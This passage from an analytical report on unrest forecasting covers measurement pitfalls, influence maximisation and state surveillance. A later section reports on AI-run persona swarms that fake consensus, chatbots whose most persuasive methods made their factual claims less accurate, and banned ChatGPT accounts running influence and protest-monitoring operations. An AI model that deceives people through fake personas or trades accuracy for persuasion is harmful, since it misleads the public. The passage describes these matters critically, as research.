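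Only 37 students marched, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the size of the effects. The direction of the effects is more certain because it is the same in two separate groups, although the result in the first group is only weakly significant. A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result, since it would have made students who heard of high turnout more likely to march, not less. The students reported their own attendance, but a separate test suggested that they answered sensitive questions honestly, except about their support for violence.

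Cantoni and colleagues offer several explanations. If a march needs a certain number of people, no one else is needed once enough are going. Students with a stronger concern for others were more likely to march, as one would expect if they saw the march as a shared task. The students also thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Some may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small crowd.

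Other studies point towards imitation. Cantoni and colleagues cite research finding that the spread of a social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa increased protest turnout, and that Chilean students were more likely to protest if their peers did. These studies can't isolate the effect of expected turnout, because people also learn from phones and friends when and where to meet and what the government has done. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used indirect payments, assigned at random, to get some Hong Kong students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. The experiment also varied how many of a student's classmates received the offer, to test whether social ties explained the lasting effect.

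The findings are compatible, since someone may want to march with friends and still feel less needed when the crowd is large. The Hong Kong marches were part of a long movement in a city that then protected the right to assemble. Cantoni and colleagues think imitation may be stronger in a single protest that will either bring down a dictator or fail. A forecaster therefore may not know whether predicting a big crowd will raise or lower turnout.

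None of these experiments showed people a computer's forecast. The Hong Kong students learned about the plans of people at their own university, which probably matter more to them than a stranger's estimate for the whole city. The figure also overstated turnout, since 17 percent planned to march and 3 percent did.

### A false ranking of songs

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, who had worked on the Music Lab experiment, tested whether false information could become self-fulfilling. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the popularity rankings in an online music market, so that the most downloaded songs appeared to be the least popular. They then let new visitors listen to and download the songs. In all, 12,207 people took part.

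For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking as a whole did not come true, partly because the best songs climbed back up. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this can happen. If many people follow the crowd but a substantial number choose what they think is best, the better option becomes more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too.

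A false turnout forecast would be harder to correct, because people can't try out a march before deciding whether to go, as visitors to the music site could listen to a song before downloading it. If a false forecast of a tiny crowd keeps people at home, the crowd will be tiny and the forecast will look right. Weekly marches, like those in Leipzig, give people a chance to compare the forecast with the crowd and stop believing a source that keeps getting it wrong.

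### When someone prevents the protest

A forecast can also change an event when the police or a ministry acts on it, even if no protester reads it. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) describes how Zimbabwe's authorities saw signs in March 2011 that the opposition was planning a march, sent out riot police and arrested organisers. No march took place. An alert for that march would have counted as a false alarm, even if the march would have gone ahead had the authorities not intervened.

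The same problem arises when nobody uses force. If a ministry reads an alert about a teachers' strike and prevents it by paying the teachers, the strike never enters the record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a parallel in medicine, where people predict an illness to prevent it, and notes that acting on predictions can lower a model's measured performance.

Suppose 100 protests are on the way. A system sends 100 alerts, of which 80 are correct, and the police stop half of the protests they hear about. The record will contain 60 protests, 40 that the system forecast and 20 that it missed. Precision appears to be 40 percent instead of 80, and recall 67 percent instead of 80. In general,

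recorded precision = true precision × (1 − share of forecast protests prevented)

so a system whose users act on its alerts more effectively will look worse. The error can also go the other way. If riot police arrive because of a mistaken alert and their presence starts a fight, the false alarm becomes a hit.

Retraining the model on this record makes the problem worse. The model learns that a union notice followed by angry posts leads to a protest only half as often as it used to, so it lowers its probabilities. If the police act only on high probabilities, they stop acting, the protests return, and the next round of retraining raises the probabilities again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys methods that try to anticipate such shifts. Applying these methods to protests would require data on how the police respond to each forecast, which police forces rarely publish.

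Prevention also removes the easiest protests to forecast. In the model that Andirin and colleagues propose, a government blocks a protest when

probability of protest > cost of blocking it ÷ loss if it goes ahead

If blocking a protest harms the government a quarter as much as the protest would, the government blocks every protest it considers more than 25 percent likely. Only protests that looked unlikely still happen, so a forecaster with the same information as the government could never be right to put the chance of one above 25 percent, however good the model. Organisers respond by planning in secret, which is more work but harder to detect. An alert system such as EMBERS, which found many protests by scanning public announcements, would then lose its best source.

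The researchers use the predictability of protests to measure prevention. They collected alerts from 2010 to 2019 by Crisis24, a risk management firm that warns clients about disruption, and checked whether its analysts had flagged each protest at least a day ahead. In the average country, they had flagged about 46 percent of protest days. A month in which the analysts flagged no protests is a sign of possible prevention. In Thailand, this measure still showed prevention after martial law formally ended in April 2015, which matches reports from the time. But a month may also lack announced protests because nobody is angry, so the measure gives only an upper limit on prevention.

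A protest can also be missing from the record because repression, or the fear of it, kept it from happening. Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), distinguish preventive repression, such as curfews and early arrests, from self-censorship, in which people don't protest because they expect repression if they do. Groups that protest despite preventive repression are unusually determined, so a model trained on them may predict other people's behavior poorly.

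To deal with this, the researchers looked for something that changes the number of protests but not a government's willingness to repress, and chose rain. They used daily data for 1,159 African provinces from 1990 to 2012, and later corrected errors in the data (Ritter and Monroe, 2024). In the corrected results, a simple comparison links each extra protest or similar event to 0.23 more acts of repression. Using rainfall to isolate the effect of protest gives 0.27 in democracies and about zero in non-democracies, where the researchers expect more preventive repression.

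This fits their argument that prevention hides the usual link between protest and repression. But the method relies on rain keeping hesitant people at home, and in the corrected results for African democracies, heavier rain on a given day goes with slightly more dissent, as it does in the American states they studied. The logic of a censored record is sound without this evidence, but the rainfall study is a weak guide to how much the record leaves out.

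### Telling a wrong forecast from an averted protest

A quiet day after an alert may mean that the forecast was wrong or that someone prevented the protest, and evaluators can't tell which from the record of protests alone. The simplest improvement is to record what people did in response to each alert. Evaluators could then sort outcomes into protest, no protest and prevented protest. They should count a protest as prevented only if there is independent evidence of it, such as a call to march, a permit application or arrests of organisers. Otherwise the police could claim to have prevented a protest whenever an alert was followed by a quiet day.

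The police are likely to act on the most convincing alerts. Scoring only the alerts that nobody acted on would therefore lower the score, because those alerts would be weaker than average.

A research team can also seal its forecasts by lodging the probabilities with an outside body and opening them after the date has passed, so that nobody can react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts private. EMBERS came fairly close to this, because its alerts went to IARPA and MITRE in the United States and not, as far as the published accounts show, to the police in Latin America. Sealing a forecast doesn't remove the effect of other warnings, since local police could still read the same public announcements and act on them.

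When users act only on forecasts above a fixed probability, evaluators can compare cases just above and just below that threshold. If the police respond to forecasts of 50 percent or more, towns at 49 and 51 percent should be almost equally likely to have a protest without a response. A sharp drop in protests at 50 percent would be evidence that the response prevented some. This method works with ordinary records if nobody alters forecasts to move them across the threshold, but it measures the effect only for cases near 50 percent.

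The most convincing design is to withhold some alerts at random. Suppose a system produces 400 alerts of similar strength and delivers half of them. These results are invented:

| | Alerts | Followed by a protest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Withheld | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Delivered | 200 | 90 (45%) |

The withheld alerts show that the forecasts have a precision of 70 percent when nobody receives them. Comparing the rows shows that delivering the other 200 alerts averted about 50 protests. If the forecasts had been poor, both rows would have shown low figures. Evaluators would need to keep neighbouring towns in the same group, because a protest that the police block in one town may move to the next.

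A trial like this would be hard to justify if sending an alert led police to stop lawful marches, or if withholding one left people exposed to violence. It would suit a labour mediator who has time to visit only half of the workplaces where a strike looks likely. Choosing those workplaces at random would be fair, and comparing them with the rest would show whether strikes didn't happen because the mediator settled the disputes or because the forecasts were wrong.

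## Does accurate prediction make manipulation possible?

The planners of Project Camelot wanted both to predict revolutions and to influence them, as if the second ability came with the first. People who worry about unrest forecasting often assume the same thing. Spelled out, the assumption is an argument with four premises:

1. The model correctly predicts who will join a protest, or where and when one will happen.
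2. The signs it relies on are causes of the protest.
3. The person using the model can change those causes.
4. The change still works after organisers, opponents and bystanders have responded to it.

If all four premises are true, whoever holds the forecast can steer the crowd. The first premise holds fairly well for announced marches but poorly for new uprisings. It also holds less well for individuals than for places. In the Hong Kong experiment, most of the students who expected to march stayed away. Even a perfect forecast would guarantee only the first premise, and any of the other three could still be false.

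### Deleting the hashtag

Suppose that activists in 200 of a country's 1,000 towns are planning a march. Where there is a plan, the march goes ahead 90 percent of the time, and a local hashtag takes off 80 percent of the time because the activists and their friends are discussing it. Nobody marches in the other 800 towns, but the hashtag takes off in 5 percent of them for unrelated reasons. If the hashtag has no effect of its own, the results are:

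| | Towns | Marches | Share with a march |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hashtag takes off | 200 | 144 | 72% |
| Hashtag stays quiet | 800 | 36 | 4.5% |

The hashtag predicts marches very well, with an AUC of about 0.87. A minister who sees the table might order the platform to delete the hashtag everywhere, hoping to lower the chance of a march in every town to 4.5 percent. But the activists already have a date, some speakers and a list of phone numbers, so all 180 marches would still go ahead, and the deletion would only remove the forecaster's best signal.

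Statisticians write the difference like this:

P(march | no hashtag) = 4.5%

P(march | do(no hashtag)) = 18%

The first line describes towns where the hashtag happened to stay quiet, and the second describes towns where someone made it quiet. An ordinary forecasting model estimates the first. More data of the same kind will make that estimate more precise, but it won't provide an estimate of the second. For that, the forecaster needs either an experiment or a record of the common cause, which here is the activists' plan. Among towns with a plan, marches are equally common with and without the hashtag, which would have warned the minister that silencing it was unlikely to prevent them.

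Real hashtags may well have some effect. If half the marchers learned the meeting place from one, deleting it would shrink the march, at least until the organisers shared the address another way. The fourth premise concerns this kind of workaround. The third premise fails for many of the variables in country models. A large population, for example, may make unrest more likely, but nobody can reduce it within days. The third premise also fails for the best short-range predictor, which is whether people protested the day before.

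The same gap appears when someone wants to enlarge a crowd and has to decide whom to call. A model may give each person a probability of marching, but what the caller needs is

effect of a call = P(marches | called) − P(marches | not called)

Predicting whether someone will march doesn't show whether a phone call would change their decision. Someone with a 95 percent chance of marching will probably go anyway, and someone with a 1 percent chance will probably stay at home whatever the caller says. Eva Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) reports a similar problem in field experiments with companies trying to keep customers. The customers most likely to leave were often not the ones an offer persuaded to stay. Choosing customers by how strongly they responded to the offer worked better, but companies first had to measure those responses by trying the offer on customers chosen at random.

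### Choosing whom to approach first

Computer scientists have studied a more ambitious version of this choice, called influence maximisation. It began as the marketing problem of choosing which ten people should get free samples in order to set off the most recommendations. A political organiser with ten volunteers to recruit could face the same problem. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos proved the best-known result in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2015), which expands two earlier conference papers.

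In one model of how ideas spread, each person who takes up an idea gets a single chance to pass it to each friend and succeeds with a known probability. On a large network, all known methods are too slow to find the ten people who would spread the idea furthest if they started it. But a simple method does surprisingly well. It picks the person who would reach the most others, then the person who would add the most to that reach, and so on up to ten.

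The method works because of diminishing returns: the more people are already spreading the idea, the less a new recruit adds. Let *B* be the best spread that any *k* people could achieve. If the method has reached a spread of *G* so far, at least one member of the best group would add (*B* − *G*)/*k* or more. Each pick therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap, and after *k* picks

remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* × *B* < *B*/e

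With ten picks, the method achieves at least 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of the best possible spread. With more picks, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

The guarantee is 63 percent of the best spread that any starting group of the same size could achieve, which may be tiny. If the ideal ten organisers would bring out 300 people in a city of a million, the guarantee is about 190 people.

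The guarantee also depends on how behaviour spreads. Kempe and colleagues extend it to a threshold model, but only by treating each person's threshold as a random draw that nobody knows beforehand. With fixed thresholds, as in Granovetter's riot, diminishing returns can disappear. If everyone in a crowd will join once ten others have, recruiting nine people brings out nobody else, but recruiting a tenth brings out everyone. Kempe and colleagues prove that for networks with fixed thresholds, no efficient method can guarantee even a small fraction of the best result, unless P = NP. The guarantee therefore fails for the kind of model that best explains why riots are hard to predict, although this is a worst-case result and the problem may be easier on real networks.

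Even the favourable case assumes that someone knows how likely each person is to influence each friend. Researchers estimate these probabilities from past behaviour, with a margin of error. *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016) found that as those margins widen, the share of the best possible spread that a planner can count on drops rapidly. It also found that earlier methods of learning the probabilities may leave the margins so wide that this share is small.

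Knowing who is connected to whom may not help an organiser much. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) studied the same one-chance model on many kinds of random network. They found that either the ideal starting group spreads the idea only a little, or a slightly larger group chosen at random spreads it further. An organiser would then do better to recruit a few more volunteers than to pay for data on everyone's friendships.

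Field trials have tested a cheaper way to find well-connected people, which is to pick friends of randomly chosen people. On average, your friends have more friends than you do, because popular people are on many people's lists of friends. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested this method with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. In some villages, they chose households at random to receive 22 months of visits about the health of mothers and babies. In others, they chose a friend of each random household instead. They then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice across each village, including among people who received no visits.

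Choosing households through friends was clearly more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes. For example, bringing a village to the same level of belief that fathers should attend prenatal check-ups required targeting 39 percent of households when they were chosen at random, but 32 percent when they were chosen through friends. The average reduction across the 34 outcomes was 7.4 percentage points, which overstates the method's benefit because it excludes the outcomes where it did not clearly help. Measured among households that received no visits, the reduction was about 1.5 points. Knowledge also spread more readily than practices did, so spreading a message may not be enough to bring people out to protest.

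Popular people may be a poor starting point for spreading risky behaviour. *The influence paradox*, published in 2026, repeats an older simulation in which the ten best-connected people in a group of 100 go first. Everyone eventually followed when friendships were scattered at random, but only a little over half did when most friendships ran through a few very popular people. One popular friend is not enough to persuade someone who needs several friends to join first. In data from an earlier Honduran trial, the use of chlorine to purify water also spread less in villages where friendships were more concentrated, but with only nine villages to compare, some other difference between them could be responsible.

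### Prediction and control in simulated societies

Most evidence on whether good forecasters are also good at steering is indirect, because nobody can let two teams loose on the same country and compare the results. DARPA's Ground Truth programme came close by using simulated countries. Four teams each built an artificial society out of simple rules. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), in *Does big data serve policy?*, describe them from the viewpoint of one of the two research teams that had to study these societies without knowing the rules. One was a city where people worked, made friends and caught diseases. Another had regional elections and competing groups, a third faced hurricanes, and the fourth was a state in crisis with an insurgency, food shortages and popular unrest. (The inhabitants followed programmed rules and were not language models playing people.)

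In each of three phases, the research teams had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen next, and prescribe policies that would bring about a stated goal, such as more friendships or fewer casualties. The builders then ran the policies and recorded the effects. Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, give the share of each team's answers that fell within an acceptable range:

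| Society and phase | Chicago: predict / prescribe | Johns Hopkins: predict / prescribe |
|---|---:|---:|
| City, 1 | 17% / 25% | 33% / 25% |
| City, 2 | 35% / 100% | 4% / 100% |
| City, 3 | 32% / 100% | 28% / 100% |
| Elections, 1 | 14% / 67% | 14% / 67% |
| Elections, 2 | 11% / 50% | 20% / 33% |
| Elections, 3 | 50% / 33% | 75% / 83% |
| Hurricanes, 1 | 25% / 87% | 25% / 77% |
| Hurricanes, 2 | 13% / 40% | 13% / 40% |
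| Hurricanes, 3 | 44% / 83% | 31% / 66% |

There is little sign that skill at prediction brought skill at prescription. In the second phase of the city, the Johns Hopkins team got 4 percent of its predictions right and all of its prescriptions. The fairest comparison is between two teams facing the same questions. The teams differed on both scores in only three of the nine cases, and the better predictor was also the better prescriber in two of those three. Across all 18 pairs of scores, the correlation is about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few cases.

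The table is reassuring but also slightly alarming, because the teams often steered a society they could barely predict. Part of the reason may be that prediction was the harder test. A prediction has to be close to the right number, while a policy may only have to push in the right direction. The teams could also ask the builders for data on what various interventions did, and few governments can get such data for a real city. They did not need a good causal map, since they found at most 27 percent of the true causal links, and Naugle and colleagues report that the teams made little use of their own explanations when predicting and prescribing.

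The programme provides the least evidence about the state in crisis, the society most relevant to this question. A fault in the results for that state prevented the evaluators from scoring either predictions or prescriptions.

### How far messages move people

The largest published experiment in political mobilisation did not forecast how individuals would behave. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. One group of about 600,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and another group of about the same size saw no reminder. Bond, Fariss and colleagues used public voting records to check who had actually voted, and reported the results in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012).

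People who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The plain reminder had no measurable effect. Including the effect on friends of those who saw the message, the researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, or roughly one for every 180 people who received it. Facebook could produce that many votes from a small effect on each person because it reached 60 million people at once, and it could measure the effect because it could withhold the message from some users at random. An accurate model of who votes would not have given an outsider that reach or the ability to run the experiment.

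Chatbots have larger effects on the people who talk to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. An average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved it by about 16. Filling the conversation with factual claims increased persuasion most, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

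Tailoring the argument to personal information added surprisingly little, less than one point. A model that predicts what each citizen thinks would supply this kind of information, so this evidence suggests that prediction would give little help to a persuader who already has people's attention.

Persuasion is harder in elections. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same year, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, where people presumably had less settled views of the candidates, opponents shifted by around 10 points.

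These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but they come from paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a chatbot. Someone trying to steer a real crowd has to get its attention first, and opponents may use chatbots too. The experiments also measured opinions and voting intentions rather than actions, and the Hong Kong students show that an intention to march can be a poor guide to whether someone marches.

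Covert operations have much more trouble getting attention. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned. One posed as ordinary Americans complaining that data centres were raising their electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found no sign that the first group's posts had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. It put the second group in the lowest category of a standard scale of reach, because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts got little or no response.

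People behind the second group also asked ChatGPT to assess the risk to public opinion from protests, petitions and crowd movements in Shanghai. So they wanted both to anticipate unrest and to influence opinion, but OpenAI does not report that the assessments made their posts more effective. The wider network targeted OpenAI itself, which gives the company a reason to publicise the case but little reason to understate the network's reach. Two failures don't show that such operations always fail, since the ones investigators catch may be the clumsy ones.

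In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, used two Facebook pages to call opposing demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston at the same hour. A few dozen people came. The agency could do this without a forecast because the two groups already disliked each other. Its wider effect on opinion seems to have been small. In a 2023 study of Twitter users, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the agency's posts during the 2016 election campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

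Some researchers think AI will remove the limits that held such operations back. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of many AI-run personas that could keep consistent identities for months, join real communities and adjust their tactics to what works. They worry most about false consensus, where a reader mistakes hundreds of coordinated accounts for hundreds of independent people.

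The warning should be taken seriously because it fits the theory of uprisings well. In the models of Kuran and Lohmann, whether people join depends largely on what they believe about each other, and fake personas can influence those beliefs. They could also learn by trial and error, as the Ground Truth teams did, without a good forecast. Readers may not notice them. In 2025 a Reddit debating forum learned that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there without telling users, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor.

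The paper is a warning and does not measure an effect on turnout. The weakest step in its argument is that a false impression of a crowd would produce a real one. In Hong Kong, news of a higher expected turnout made students less likely to join a march, so a swarm that faked enthusiasm for a march like that could have shrunk it. Anyone planning the deception would need to know in advance which way people would react, and forecasters can't yet predict that.

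### Stopping a crowd takes less knowledge

The evidence so far suggests that a forecaster has little power to make people act, but preventing them from acting is easier. If the police close a square, nobody can march there, whatever their reasons. The second premise is then unnecessary, because the police don't have to influence the causes of the protest. A government that controls the streets and can order networks shut down easily satisfies the third. The police need only a place and a time, or the organisers' names, which a daily alert system tries to supply.

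Governments can also suppress protests with poor forecasts. Under the blocking rule that Andirin and colleagues propose, a government that thinks a protest would hurt it 20 times as much as closing a few streets will close them whenever the forecast chance of a protest is above 5 percent. An alarm that is right 7.5 percent of the time would be enough to justify closing the streets under this rule, though too weak to justify evacuating an embassy. Most of the closures would be pointless, but much of the burden would fall on people who wanted to use the square rather than on the government.

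It is less clear how much a model adds to what the police already know. Rory Truex's *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* (2019) found that Chinese authorities detain more dissidents around politically sensitive dates. They need only a calendar to do this. But a model can scan for announcements in hundreds of towns at once and pick up dates that no calendar lists.

China's online censorship is the best-studied system for keeping crowds from forming, and much of it works without prediction. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. Censors left up much of the harsh criticism of the government. They concentrated on sudden bursts of discussion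 about events that might bring people together, and removed posts that supported the government as well as those that attacked it. In a later experiment, the researchers submitted their own posts to 100 sites and found similar results. The censors mostly reacted to bursts that had already started, usually within a day.

The government also changes the subject. In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of one Chinese district, containing more than 43,000 posts that officials had written while posing as ordinary citizens. Most of the posts praised the country, its history or the Communist Party, and few argued with critics. They came in bursts, often when protest seemed likely. The researchers estimate that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year. Their work is strong evidence of what the government fears and how it responds. It doesn't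 measure how many protests the deletions and posts prevented, and a government may spend heavily on methods that have little effect.

The fourth premise still applies to suppression, and it sometimes fails badly. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, describes how China suddenly blocked Instagram during Hong Kong's 2014 protests and many users got software to get round the block. The software also gave them access to sites that China had banned long before. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in early September 2025, and the ban helped set off the uprising that removed the government days later. In Bangladesh, killings were followed by more protests from mid-July 2024.

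Evidence on shutdowns is harder to interpret. Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) argues that protests spread to more parts of Cairo when Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, partly because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. But organisers had already called a huge protest for that day, so some of the spread would probably have happened anyway. Governments also tend to shut down networks when they expect trouble, so a simple count of protests before and after will overstate how much shutdowns increase protest.

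These failures mostly involve public measures. Quiet action against organisers may work better. Using internal records of the Guatemalan National Police, Christopher Sullivan found in 2016 that repression aimed at open protest was followed by more protest, while repression aimed at covert organising was followed by less. Guatemala's police worked alongside an army fighting a brutal civil war, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other countries. If the pattern holds elsewhere, advance warning is the most dangerous thing a forecast can give a repressive government, because it lets the police act against organisers before there is an open protest that repression could inflame.

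## Who uses unrest forecasts, and what follows

Groups other than police forces also act on warnings of unrest. Each group responds differently to the same warning, and who is harmed by a wrong warning depends on which group acts on it.

| User | Usual response to a warning | Who pays for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Aid agency | Moves supplies, money or staff | People elsewhere who needed them |
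| Insurer | Raises the premium or drops the cover | Property owners in the area |
| Company | Reroutes goods, closes a site | The company and staff who lose a shift |
| Embassy | Tells its citizens to avoid an area | Local shops and hotels |
| Intelligence service | Briefs ministers | The service, when ministers trust it less |
| Police | Sends officers, closes streets, arrests people | People who wanted to march |

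### Aid, insurance and business

Aid agencies probably benefit least from protest forecasts. The UN's emergency fund releases some money before disasters, under plans that set the trigger in advance, but these plans mostly cover floods, droughts and storms. Governments rarely object to an agency monitoring river levels. If a plan were triggered by a predicted revolt, however, the government would learn that the agency expected one, and the agency could lose its access to the country.

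Insurers need a probability they can multiply:

expected yearly loss = chance of a riot at the site × share of value destroyed × value

If a $50 million factory has a 2 percent chance each year of a riot that would destroy a tenth of it, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A model that puts every probability at twice its true value also doubles the expected loss, so insurers care more than most users about whether the probabilities are right.

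They also care about how many sites could burn in the same week. In July 2021, riots in two South African provinces led to claims of about 32 billion rand against Sasria, the country's state-owned riot insurer, which needed government money to pay them. A model that correctly estimated each shop's average risk could still have missed the danger of one wave of unrest hitting thousands of shops.

An insurer's response can harm people who never rioted. After the American riots of the 1960s, many insurers stopped covering property in the affected neighbourhoods, which made it harder to run a shop or get a mortgage there. Congress responded in 1968 by offering riot reinsurance to companies that joined state plans to cover such areas.

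Most companies use warnings to protect staff and deliveries, but some forecast collective action by their own workers. In 2020 *Business Insider* reported that Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores for their risk of unionising, using measures that included racial diversity and distance to the nearest union office. The company could then concentrate on the stores with the highest scores, which is closer to steering workers than to preparing for what they might do.

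Embassies have the easiest decision, because a message telling citizens to avoid a square on Saturday costs almost nothing.

### The CIA's three to five days

In October 2016 Andrew Hallman, who ran the CIA's new digital directorate, said at a public event that the agency could anticipate some unrest "three to five days out". Nextgov's *CIA Can Anticipate Social Unrest ‘Three to Five Days’ Out* (2016) reports that he credited machine learning, social science research on coups and instability, and the growing supply of open data.

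Hallman named no country or event and gave no count of false alarms, and his claim covered only "some instances". The number of false alarms matters because an agency that warned about every tense country every week would also anticipate some unrest. Hallman was describing the achievements of a directorate that was about a year old, which is another reason to want the figures.

The claim is still believable for protests that people had announced. By 2015 EMBERS, using only open sources, was sending alerts an average of nearly ten days before the first news report, and the CIA had secret sources as well. But Hallman's statement gives no reason to think that the agency could foresee the start of a spontaneous uprising.

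A good warning can also go unused. On 5 January 2021, the FBI's office in Norfolk, Virginia, relayed online posts calling for "war" at the US Capitol the next day. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, later found that agencies had identified threats of violence beforehand but some had not fully processed or shared them. After South Africa's 2021 riots, the minister for state security said the police had received intelligence in advance, but the police minister denied it.

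### What Chinese systems claim and what they have shown

The boldest claims about predicting unrest for political control come from China. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, collected many of them from procurement documents, state media and police announcements. They warn that officials and vendors have a motive to exaggerate, and that some of the claimed capabilities may be marketing or propaganda. They did not try to check each claim.

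| System | Stated purpose | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Camera platform in Zhangjiang, Shanghai | Detect crowds in real time and raise an alarm | Procurement document, 2023 |
| Shanghai's "Public Security Brain" | Spot risks early and prevent crime | Party-owned newspaper, 2019 |
| Local police platforms using the DeepSeek language model | Assess and predict risks, direct officers | Police announcements, 2025 |
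| Opinion monitoring in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean | Follow online topics and give early warning | A state-funded laboratory's website |

The Zhangjiang platform would detect a crowd that had already formed. Its procurement document is good evidence of what the town government wanted to buy, but it does not specify which gatherings should set off an alarm. The language laboratory's plan comes closest to forecasting protest, because its stated aim is to catch online discussion before it grows into a serious incident, but this is still a research goal. None of the four claims comes with a list of demonstrations that the system correctly predicted, missed or wrongly predicted.

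The evidence that Chinese police can identify protesters afterwards is stronger. In November 2022, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities traced even some protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. If the police had a forecast of the protests, it did not enable them to prevent the crowds from gathering.

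OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. The users wrote sales material for a tool that would search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

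OpenAI could not verify any of these claims. The tool did not run on OpenAI's models, and the code that one user asked ChatGPT to fix mostly referred to a small open model from Meta. Such a tool is feasible, since EMBERS's planned protest model did much the same thing a decade earlier with a list of phrases. The doubt is about whether Chinese agencies used this one. An accurate report could matter a great deal to someone with parents in Xinjiang who attends a protest in Berlin, even though missing a protest would matter little to the agencies.

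In October 2025, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described another banned user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people the police had classed as high-risk, a term the proposal did not define. It would forecast who will arrive somewhere, which is easy when they have already booked a ticket. OpenAI saw only the proposal and could not tell whether anyone built the system.

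### Protest monitoring in the United States

American police have bought similar help finding protests on social media. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California published records showing that the company Geofeedia had promoted its service to police as a way to monitor protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then cut off Geofeedia's access to their data. In 2020 *The Intercept* reported that another company, Dataminr, was sending police the times and places of Black Lives Matter protests that it had found in tweets. Dataminr said it provided news alerts, not surveillance, but an alert about a public march contains the same information whether it goes to a newsroom or to the police.

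A Geofeedia sales document described how, on 27 April 2015, Baltimore County police detected talk among high-school students about going to a protest at Mondawmin Mall and intercepted some of them. It was the day of the funeral of Freddie Gray, a Black man who had died after being injured in police custody. A flyer calling for a "purge" at the mall was also circulating online. Officers in riot gear went to the mall, which is a transport hub, and buses and trains stopped serving it as school ended, leaving many students unable to get home. Some began throwing stones, and by evening there was a riot.

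Police saw the violence as the event they had been warned about. Teachers and parents who were there said the police response had trapped and provoked the students. Both accounts may be partly right, since some students may have come to fight and others only to catch a bus. By prompting the police response, the alert may have helped cause the riot.

### France in October 2026

During the protests of autumn 2026, French police used or tested AI to detect events on camera, search video afterwards and make forecasts. The protests began in September with school students angry about teacher shortages and dilapidated buildings, and a movement against the cost of living joined them. The Interior Ministry counted 550,000 people at 110 marches on 17 October (Mushro 2026, *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*). There was looting that weekend.

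Detection software analyses live camera footage and alerts an operator. A 2023 decree listed eight things it could look for, including fires, fallen people, dense crowds and sudden crowd movements. Officials present it as an aid to officers, who always check the alert, according to Hans Lucas' photo series *Les 30 000 caméras de la préfecture de police*. Such software can also have a non-political purpose, such as crowd safety. In Seoul in October 2022, callers warned the police for almost four hours before a crowd crush in which 159 people died.

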